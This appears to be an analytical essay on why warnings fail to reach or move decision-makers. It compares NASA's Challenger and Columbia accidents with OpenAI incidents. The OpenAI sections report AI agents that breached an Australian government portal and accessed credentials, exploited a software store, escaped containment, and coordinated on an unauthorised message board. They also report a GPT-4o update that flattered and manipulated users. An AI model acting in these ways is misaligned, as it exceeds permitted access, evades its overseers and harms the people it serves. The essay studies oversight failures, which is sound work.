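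Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The team found it while searching billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about it in the 54 days before that, so the delay up to then was a failure to notice. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, at least 29 days after the team recorded the incident. Diffusion of responsibility could explain only this second delay.

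Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when a committee member asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon replied that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical counterparts. He also said that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for what to disclose voluntarily.

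None of these reasons is diffusion of responsibility. People who wait for more facts have made a decision, even if a bad one, and people who look for a technical contact have accepted that somebody should make contact. The missing standard comes closest, because without a rule it may have been unclear whose job it was to tell Australia. OpenAI had complained in early September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by models, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

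There is less evidence about who knew. The security team did, and by September so did some of the company's lawyers. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage, says that the legal and security teams prepared the email together, using AI for some of the wording. Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and the breach did not come up. Either Altman knew about it and missed an easy chance to tell the government in person, or he had still not heard about it after almost three weeks.

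In Information Age's account of the hearing, Kwon names no person or team responsible for notifying Australia. That would fit diffusion of responsibility, with the security team perhaps leaving the matter to the lawyers and the lawyers waiting for the security team. It would fit equally well if one manager with clear authority chose to hold the email until the investigation had gone further. Employees' messages from August could settle the question, particularly if someone wrote that they thought another team had already told the Australians. Without such evidence, calling the delay diffusion would be a guess. Kwon's explanation also deserves some caution, since a company would rather say it was being thorough than that nobody was in charge.

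The account was still incomplete after the extra weeks. OpenAI said in the email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, when the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it was saying that the model had accessed them, as Anews reports. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

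OpenAI now notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. Kwon said it had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. But OpenAI had also begun to monitor models in real time during training, so it is unclear how much the new rule contributed to the faster notice. Workload may also have been a factor in August, because by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

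On the Australian side, the email arrived in an inbox for security tips from the public. A team had the job of checking the inbox once a day, although this kind of inbox seems to make it easy for everyone to leave a message to somebody else. The team found the email after almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, although it rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email.

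Australia's AI Safety Institute also heard nothing until that Saturday. When an aide to the responsible minister asked whether the agency had involved the institute, Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, said no. His staff had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw, and he offered to get in touch the following week. He had knowingly put the task off, so this was not diffusion of responsibility either. The aide suggested briefing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

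## Structural secrecy: how warnings are lost on the way up

Even when staff report a danger promptly and their managers pass the report on, the person with the authority to act may not learn how serious it is. Diane Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure can conceal the seriousness of a problem from the people meant to oversee it. She applies the term to the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia in a chapter of a spaceflight history published by NASA (2006).

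Suppose a tester writes that a model reached an outside server and that she doesn't know how. Her manager's weekly summary lists "one network anomaly, under investigation", and the director's update lists "no blocking issues". The director now has no reason to stop the test. The tester spoke up and nobody set out to hide anything, so this is neither employee silence nor concealment.

Vaughan argues that an organisation's structure affects how people interpret information as well as whether they receive it. NASA's senior officials and safety reviewers depended on the project groups for engineering analysis. Once those groups had decided that a fault was acceptable, that judgement went up the hierarchy, and reviewers at all four levels of review before each launch endorsed it. Even a reviewer who read every page might see the problem only as the project group saw it.

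Vaughan criticises the presidential commission on Challenger for calling the problem a "communication failure" and blaming individual middle managers. The commission's explanation implies that better managers would have passed the warnings on, but on her account their successors would have received the same reassuring summaries and sent them upwards too.

### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

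On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. While it was in orbit, engineers had asked three times for military pictures of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened to each request. Vaughan worked for the board and largely wrote one of the report's chapters, so the report's agreement with her theory does not independently confirm it. However, the board also printed many of the emails, logs and meeting transcripts, so readers can judge for themselves.

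Photo analysts spotted the strike the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, for pictures.

On 21 January, Bob White of United Space Alliance, the contractor responsible for most shuttle operations, phoned Lambert Austin, a senior shuttle manager at Johnson Space Center. White's employees, who were helping to assess the damage, were worried. Later that day Rodney Rocha, NASA's co-chair of the assessment team, emailed his own engineering managers to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance".

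None of the three used the official route. That route went through the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight, to an officer in mission control. The assessment team's position was also unclear. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" with defined duties under the shuttle programme's managers, but the engineers became a "Debris Assessment Team" that no programme manager led. Rocha therefore sent his request through the engineering department, which was partly why programme managers saw it as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

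By the morning of 22 January, calls from Hale and Austin had prompted the military to start planning how to take the pictures. Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the request. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Ham then asked four managers and flight officials whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, and all four said no, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

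Ham was also concerned that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt its experiments. According to notes the board obtained, she said nothing could be done about any damage they found. Managers added that earlier pictures had been poor, but there is no evidence that anyone at NASA or its main contractors asked how good new ones would be.

*Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reported, shortly before the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its findings, that Ham had not known about any of the three requests. But according to the board, she knew that somebody had asked for pictures and tried to find out who, although she has said she did not know that the engineers analysing the strike wanted them. She checked whether the request was official instead of asking why it had been made. The board concluded more generally that shuttle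 managers and engineers had deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety".

Some of the assessment team then misunderstood the refusal. They heard that the programme would not seek pictures and took this as the final answer to their own request, when it was partly a response to Hale's call. A contractor manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would ask for pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what the phrase meant, most of them shrugged.

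### What each level knew

The engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Boeing and NASA had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were thick. The engineers discounted the result because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer.

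For the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, they used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one of their scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged foam too light to penetrate it. According to the board, managers never received a full account of these assumptions.

At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the flight's engineering support room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the corridor. The speakers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that Crater was working far outside its tested range. But their slides were so badly constructed that they gave little prominence to the key assumptions and uncertainties.

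An hour later, McCormack summarised the findings aloud to Ham's team, who never saw the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. But he described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and did not say that they were using it on debris 400 times too large. Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

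| Who | What they knew or believed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Photo analysts | Large debris had hit the left wing at high speed | A clear view of the impact |
| Debris Assessment Team | The result depended on an untested use of Crater and on where the foam had hit | The real reason for the refusal |
| Don McCormack | The team's conclusion and its spoken warnings | A slide asking for pictures, which the team had decided to leave out |
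| Linda Ham | Engineers expected no burn-through, with some uncertainty | Crater's limits and, by her account, the team's wish for pictures |
| A safety official at Johnson | The strike was "in-family", or within past experience | The contractor's original classification of it as "out-of-family" |
| The crew | There was "absolutely no concern for entry" | The engineers' analysis, which Ham's team had not yet heard either |

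The label changed from "out-of-family" to "in-family" in less than a week. Engineers compared the foam in their logs with a similar-sized piece that had come off during a flight the previous October. That piece had hit a booster rocket rather than a wing, but the mission's managers did not examine the difference. The safety official at Johnson repeated the "in-family" label when a colleague at headquarters asked about pictures. NASA's most senior safety official left the matter to the shuttle managers.

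Structural secrecy does not explain everything that went wrong. A few hours after the cancellation, Austin replied in writing to a question from Ham, saying that foam could cause catastrophic damage and that the carbon panels were among the most critical areas. The day before, Ham had told her boss that the official reasons for continuing to fly after October's foam loss were "lousy". Most of her questions about the foam were about how it would affect the next flight, which NASA needed to launch soon to keep the space station on schedule.

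Some engineers also held back. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. He had already raised the matter once, but withholding the email was still employee silence. The team also concluded that the strike did not endanger the flight. Even if its findings had reached Ham intact, she would have received a reassuring conclusion along with the reasons to doubt it.

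### A simple model of relays

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from NASA or any AI company. Suppose a crucial fact, such as "nobody has tested this program on debris this large", must pass through four people. Each keeps it in the message with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that it arrives is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, even though each person is fairly reliable.

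Now suppose that the fact also travels through four other people. It fails to arrive only if both paths lose it, which happens with probability 0.59 × 0.59, or about 35 per cent. The second path therefore raises the chance of arrival from 41 to 65 per cent.

The benefit shrinks if the paths meet before they reach the top, because a shared manager who doesn't pass the fact on blocks both. The table assumes that each shared manager needs to hear the fact from only one path and decides once whether to pass it on.

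| Managers whom both paths share | Chance that the fact arrives |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The last one | 61% |
| The last two | 56% |
| The last three | 49% |
| All four | 41% |

One shared manager makes little difference here because in this model he is as reliable as everyone else. If he has already decided that the problem is minor and passes the fact on only 20 per cent of the time, its chance of arriving by either of two paths falls to 15 per cent. More paths below him could not raise it above 20 per cent.

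Columbia's three requests came from different places but ended with the same small group of programme managers. Ham, Austin and Ralph Roe, who headed the shuttle's engineering office, had all taken advice from Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they regarded as an expert on the heat shield. He told them that any tile damage would be a maintenance matter and that they did not need pictures. Schomburg was not an expert on the carbon panels, so if he was wrong about the danger, all three managers were likely to make the same mistake.

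Safety staff could have provided another path for warnings, but they depended on the organisation they were checking. After Challenger, the presidential commission wanted a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organisation reporting to the centre's director. Vaughan notes in the chapter for NASA that these offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

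In the model, a company could do about as well without a second path. Cutting the chain from four people to two raises the chance of arrival to 64 per cent, and increasing each person's reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it to 66 per cent. Shortening the chain may be the easiest to arrange, but it gives the leader more messages to read, a burden the model does not include. The model also treats a fact as either present or absent, whereas McCormack passed on the uncertainty without its most important cause.

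### Why AI incidents fit existing categories badly

The foam strike's classification affected who examined it and how urgently. AI companies have a similar problem and less experience to guide them. Suppose an agent under test starts scanning the network for open connections. A security engineer may look for an intruder, trace the scan to the test and close the alert. The researcher running the test may find the behaviour clever and save the log to study later. A colleague who works on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) may ask whether the model has learned to evade restrictions and would do so elsewhere.

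All three can be right about the same event. But if the first person to see it reports it only to their own team, the other questions may go unasked. For example, the security engineer can correctly close the alert while the model continues to train.

Several details of the OpenAI case would have made this mistake easy. The agents created their message board with login details OpenAI had given them, without needing to exploit a flaw, so someone looking for a break-in would not have found one there. In early May, an agent tried to reach the internet because its spreadsheet task linked to files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, so a researcher could have regarded the episode as a badly designed exercise. The alert on 27 June was for a scan like the one above, made during a hacking test.

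OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". That is plausibly why nobody connected the separate pieces of information. The explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, because missing a new kind of problem is less embarrassing than missing an obvious one.

Jake Williams, a security specialist, disputes that the problem was hard to recognise. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), he says OpenAI's security team knew that agents were exploiting the software store but did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His criticism is strong because the store needed monitoring whether the cause was a hacker, a faulty test or a misaligned model. Confusion over categories better explains a separate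 failure, which is that the people handling the incident did not ask what messages the agents were sending each other.

Vaughan's definition could cover the OpenAI leaders who missed the significance of those messages, whether because nobody told them or because the news reached them in a form that made it seem unimportant. Showing that the company's structure was the cause would require records of who told whom, which OpenAI has not published. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders at AI companies work with different incentives and different information. That seems likely, but the resignations they cite do not show that warnings failed to reach leaders.

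Their more useful advice is that companies should investigate odd behaviour systematically rather than absorb it into an existing category of risk, as NASA did when it began to treat the foam strike as "in-family". OpenAI is developing rules that would trigger escalation for particular behaviours, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. An employee who saw agents exchanging notes could then report it without first deciding whether it was a security problem. IANS recommends setting thresholds in advance for behaviour such as scanning or unauthorised access. It also recommends comparing agents' activity across runs, since some of it looks suspicious only when seen together.

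Such lists may not cover what the next agent does, and their rules can be too broad. A rule that treated every scan as an incident would go off constantly during hacking tests, so staff would soon learn to ignore it.

### What a good filter must preserve

Leaders cannot read everything, so somebody has to decide what reaches them. NASA had a reasonable case for its official channels. After the cancellation, a NASA liaison officer asked the military to confirm future requests through those channels, so that problems nobody had properly checked would not "spin the community up". The cancelled request had already reached a four-star general. Ham's team also had plenty of other problems to deal with, and at its meeting on 21 January it discussed excess weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before the foam.

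Sending everything upwards would also hide warnings, because the important ones would be lost in the volume. The Challenger commission found that NASA's list of critical parts was so long that each entry seemed less serious. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' activity, far more than any executive could read.

A summary is good enough if the leader would make the same decision after reading the full report. McCormack's summary probably failed this test. Ham might still have refused to seek pictures if she had heard about Crater's limits, but she would have had a much better reason to ask for them. Saying "We have never tested this program on debris this large, and the engineers want pictures" would have taken under ten seconds, so lack of time was not the obstacle.

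A good filter therefore keeps the reason for any uncertainty, because a leader can do little with the word "uncertain" alone. It should also keep what the people closest to the problem are asking for, any disagreement among them, and any unfinished work. Rocha thought Ham had left the meeting on 24 January believing the analysis was complete, when one case remained. He wrote to McCormack, who corrected the impression at the next meeting. The correction did not change the outcome, since the last case was reassuring too, but Rocha could prompt it only because he knew what managers had heard. Sending each summary back to the person who raised the concern would make such corrections easier.

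People can also share good news more widely than bad. Late in Columbia's flight, Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide group that included Rocha, but shared the worst ones only with his own managers and a few engineers at Johnson. The wider group could have been left too optimistic even if everything they received was accurate.

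Leaders can test how well reports are being filtered by reading a random sample of those that did not reach them. If one discarded report in every 1,000 is serious, a leader who reads 20 a week will find about one a year. That is much too slow to catch a particular incident, but it may be enough to show that someone is discarding reports that leaders should see.

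## The burden of proof: why a warning that arrives may still be refused

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol told NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Their warning, supported by charts, reached the managers responsible for the boosters more than twelve hours before the planned launch, but Thiokol had withdrawn it by about 11 p.m.

The reversal had much to do with whether the burden of proof fell on those who said the work was safe or those who said it was not. Doubt is a reason to wait if work stops until someone shows that it is safe, but a reason to carry on if work continues until someone shows that it is dangerous.

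### The teleconference before Challenger's launch

The Rogers Commission reconstructed the evening from the participants' testimony. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had blown past them than on any other flight. Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with cold O-rings to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He feared that the main ring would seal too late, after the joint had opened too far for the backup ring to work.

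In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a manager at NASA's Marshall centre, took this as advice to delay and thought he and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, should alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Reinartz heard only some questions that needed looking into, and later confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

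The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature. He thought Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it.

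Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He could not, because he still lacked the better data he and a colleague had been seeking since October on how rubber springs back when cold. He could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness" compared with earlier flights.

Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private, and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

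Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He realised only several days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, suggested to Boisjoly that he could not have found such proof. Five of the boosters' six joints of this kind held during the launch, so a proof that all six would fail would have been wrong, even though the engineers were right about the danger.

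Some of the managers remembered a more ordinary discussion. Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and that he had relied on tests in which a ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. Hardy thought the questioning was typical of many preflight reviews. Managers should question engineers closely, and this alone does not reverse the burden of proof. How managers decide when the questions have no clear answer matters more. Thiokol's managers returned to the call, said that the cold was a concern and the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching.

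The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. That is compatible with Lund's account, because a contractor that wants to please its customer will give way more easily if the customer has also set a standard of proof that nobody can meet.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, tried a different argument while his colleagues conferred. He understood that the motor was qualified for use only between 40°F and 90°F (4°C and 32°C). He could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a mass of fuel would barely cool after hours in extreme cold. Agreeing on a limit in advance can settle who has the burden of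 proof, but McDonald and Mulloy disagreed about what this limit measured.

NASA treated a separate warning similarly the next morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, would not assure NASA that a launch was safe with ice on the pad, but NASA went ahead. The commission found that the ice did not cause the accident, but criticised NASA for again seeming to want proof of danger.

### What the charts left out

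One comparison weakened the engineers' case about temperature. Somebody on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F (24°C). If this happened in both warm and cold weather, temperature did not seem to matter. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and covered more of the joint, but he had no other evidence that temperature mattered.

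The comparison misled both sides because it left out the undamaged flights, all of which had launched at 66°F (19°C) or above.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later included those flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used data from 23 of the earlier launches and logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with another factor, here temperature. They put the probability of a catastrophic failure of the joints at 13 per cent or more at 31°F (−1°C), the launch temperature. Waiting for 60°F (16°C) would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

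No shuttle had launched within 20 degrees of 31°F, so the figure of 13 per cent depends on the trend continuing far outside the data. The statisticians also knew from the accident to examine temperature, but all the data they used were available before the launch.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident. It quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything." The engineers were therefore under pressure to produce numbers for an organisation that distrusted one of the best ways to produce them.

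Even an estimated 13 per cent chance of joint failure might not have stopped the launch. On that estimate the joints would probably have held, so a manager who wanted proof that they would probably fail could have accepted it and launched anyway.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how much proof a decision-maker should require. Suppose that a team can pause its work at a cost C. If it continues, there is a probability p of a loss L, which the pause would prevent. Continuing therefore costs p × L on average, while pausing costs C for certain. Pausing is the better choice when

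p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L

If the loss would be 50 times as bad as the pause, a pause is justified when the probability of harm is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. A manager who demands proof that harm is more likely than not is using a threshold of 50 per cent, so he refuses every warning between 2 and 50 per cent. If the probability of harm is 40 per cent, he accepts an average loss 20 times as bad as the pause he avoids. His threshold would be right only if the loss were twice as bad as the pause.

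The rule can also favour carrying on. If the loss is only five times as bad as the pause, the threshold is 20 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of harm should not stop the work.

A pause often removes only part of the risk, and p should then be the amount it removes. By the 1989 estimates, waiting for a warmer day would have cut the risk to Challenger from 13 to 2 per cent, or by 11 percentage points. Since 1/0.11 is about 9, NASA should have waited if losing the crew and the shuttle was more than about nine times as bad as the delay, and almost everyone would have thought it was.

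People can agree on the risk and still disagree about how much a precaution would disrupt. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol had first suggested waiting until the afternoon, but Mulloy was thinking of a permanent rule that could ground the shuttle until spring. He may have been right that such a rule needed more evidence, but postponing one launch to collect that evidence would have been much less disruptive, so it needed much less proof.

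The rule also means that a manager should ask whether the risk is above the threshold, rather than exactly how likely a failure is. Boisjoly could not answer the second question, but an engineer who cannot choose between 10 and 30 per cent may still be confident that the risk is above 2 per cent.

The calculation so far counts everyone's losses. A decision-maker may bear the whole cost of the delay but only a fraction f of the loss. Pausing is then in his own interest only when p > C/(f × L). The table shows the result when L = 50C.

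| Share of the loss that the decision-maker bears | Probability of harm above which a pause is in his interest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 2% | 100% |

A manager who bears 4 per cent of the loss in effect demands proof that harm is more likely than not before he will pause. If he bears less than 2 per cent, even certain harm would not make a pause worthwhile for him. Even a caring manager can reason this way, because the delay affects his own schedule and budget, while the harm may fall on people he will never meet. An AI company that postpones a model loses the sales itself, but when one company's agents escaped in July 2026, much of the damage fell on Hugging Face.

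The opposite imbalance makes people too cautious. A safety officer who would take all the blame for an accident but bears only a tenth of the cost of a delay would want to pause at a risk of 0.2 per cent. This is a fair reason not to let safety staff decide everything alone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

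Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff try the model by hand, checked it for safety problems and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests mostly looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

By its own account, OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

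The testers had no formal power to stop the release over their doubts. The safety tests that could block it mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The model had therefore passed everything OpenAI required, and the testers had little more than an impression to support their case against it.

The users' approval was also weaker evidence than it looked. People may like a model because it is more useful or because it flatters them, and OpenAI could not tell which from a small trial of whether they liked it. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. It counted the same kind of ratings in the trial, so it was partly judging the model by a score it had trained the model to raise.

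The decision can be defended. The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that odd models are common during development and it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check. If testers feel uneasy about most new models, their unease is weak evidence of a problem with any particular one, but OpenAI has given no figures on how often this happens.

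Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* nevertheless takes OpenAI's account as a sign that the company released the update prematurely. The stopping rule supports this view, though not conclusively. Cancelling an update that OpenAI had not planned to announce would have done the company little harm, and delaying it for a few more days of testing would have done less. However, OpenAI could reverse the release within about a day, which limited the possible harm from going ahead. It could not undo the advice people had already received, and it acknowledged that many of them used ChatGPT for deeply personal matters.

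OpenAI changed its rule for releases as well as the model. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the figures from users looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy. The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after researchers raised concerns, is consistent with that promise.

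Barkett and colleagues claim that AI companies in general have reversed the burden of proof. One release cannot establish that, but OpenAI's account shows that the company knew about the doubts and gave more weight to the favourable figures. In their reported reply to the emails about monitoring, executives gave priority to the schedule.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI banned the account that month but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

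Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some saw a possible real-world threat and wanted the company to inform the Canadian authorities. Others doubted the case met the standard for doing so, and the company's leaders decided not to report it.

OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral to police. In The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, the company says its threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it found no credible or imminent planning. It also says it had to weigh the danger of violence against users' privacy and the distress a police visit can cause when the evidence is weak.

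These harms would fall mostly on users who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 accounts as worrying as the attacker's, and one belongs to a future killer. Referring them all to the police would expose 999 harmless people to investigation, some of them writing fiction or in distress. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how intrusive the police are and how likely they are to prevent the attack. In this case, the police already knew the attacker. They had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI's information might have added little to what they knew, or it might have led them to look again.

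The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is harder to defend. The stopping rule depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and a danger can be serious long before it is close. The attack came more than seven months after the review, so even somebody who had correctly predicted it in June could have concluded that it was not yet imminent. It makes sense to require urgency before the police break down a door, but they can also make enquiries, and more time helps with those.

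OpenAI has since relaxed the criteria. In *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (2026), written to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, says its rules now allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack but may still pose a risk of imminent violence. The letter says OpenAI would have referred the account under these rules. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria. The company still requires an imminent and credible risk, but it is more flexible about what counts as evidence of one.

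According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, O'Leary wrote that the company had already changed its referral criteria "several months ago". Global News asked for the exact date and did not get one. If the change came before the attack, OpenAI did not make it in hindsight, which counts in its favour. But it would also mean that the new criteria called for referring the account, and nobody applied them to the June case in time. A company that lowers its threshold should review the warnings it refused under the old one. OpenAI also discovered after the attack that the shooter had a second account, and promised to improve how it detects users who return after a ban.

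The courts may reveal more about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California later in September. If the allegations are true, people whose job included protecting the company's reputation decided how much evidence of danger was enough. If they are false, the decision may have been closer to an honest judgement under a rule that was too narrow.

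### How hindsight changes the evidence

All three decisions look worse in hindsight. Investigators know which warning mattered and can read it on its own, while the people who received it had many other things to consider and did not know what would happen. Most warnings are not followed by a disaster, and nobody investigates the ones that managers rightly refused.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave participants a description of a little-known historical event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened. On average, participants who were told nothing gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while those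 told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent.

Learning the outcome also changed which facts in the description seemed important. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or as other people who did not know it would. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. Telling an investigator to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to work.

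Some of the testimony about Challenger has this weakness. William Lucas, Marshall's director, said he would have objected if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and the launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the engineers' limit. They may well be right, but both spoke after seven people had died and had reputations to protect. The chart recommending a 53°F minimum is much better evidence, because Thiokol sent it before the launch.

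Documents from the time would also help in assessing OpenAI's decisions. "Slightly off" is the company's summary, written after the update had failed, and the testers' original comments may have been stronger or weaker. Similarly, the arguments reviewers made in June 2025 are more informative than what they now remember thinking.

Hindsight bias makes a refused warning look clearer than it was, but the refusal may still have been wrong. Under the stopping rule, an unclear warning can still justify a pause. Launching Challenger at a 13 per cent risk would have been a poor decision even if the shuttle had landed safely, though hardly anyone would then have criticised it.

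### False alarms and tired staff

A low threshold for pausing produces many false alarms. If a company pauses whenever the risk reaches 2 per cent, 49 in 50 pauses prompted by warnings that only just qualify will turn out to be unnecessary. The policy can be correct and still seem alarmist to the people who live with it.

Hospitals have studied how frequent alarms affect the staff who must answer them, a problem called alarm fatigue. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent, but about 187 per bed per day were audible. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that they checked, 89 per cent were false.

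That study shows how many alarms staff face, but not whether frequent alarms make them respond less well. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) tested this by filming nurses at a children's hospital. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm if, in the previous two hours, they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action. The researchers did not assign the alarms at random, so busy shifts could explain part of the delay.

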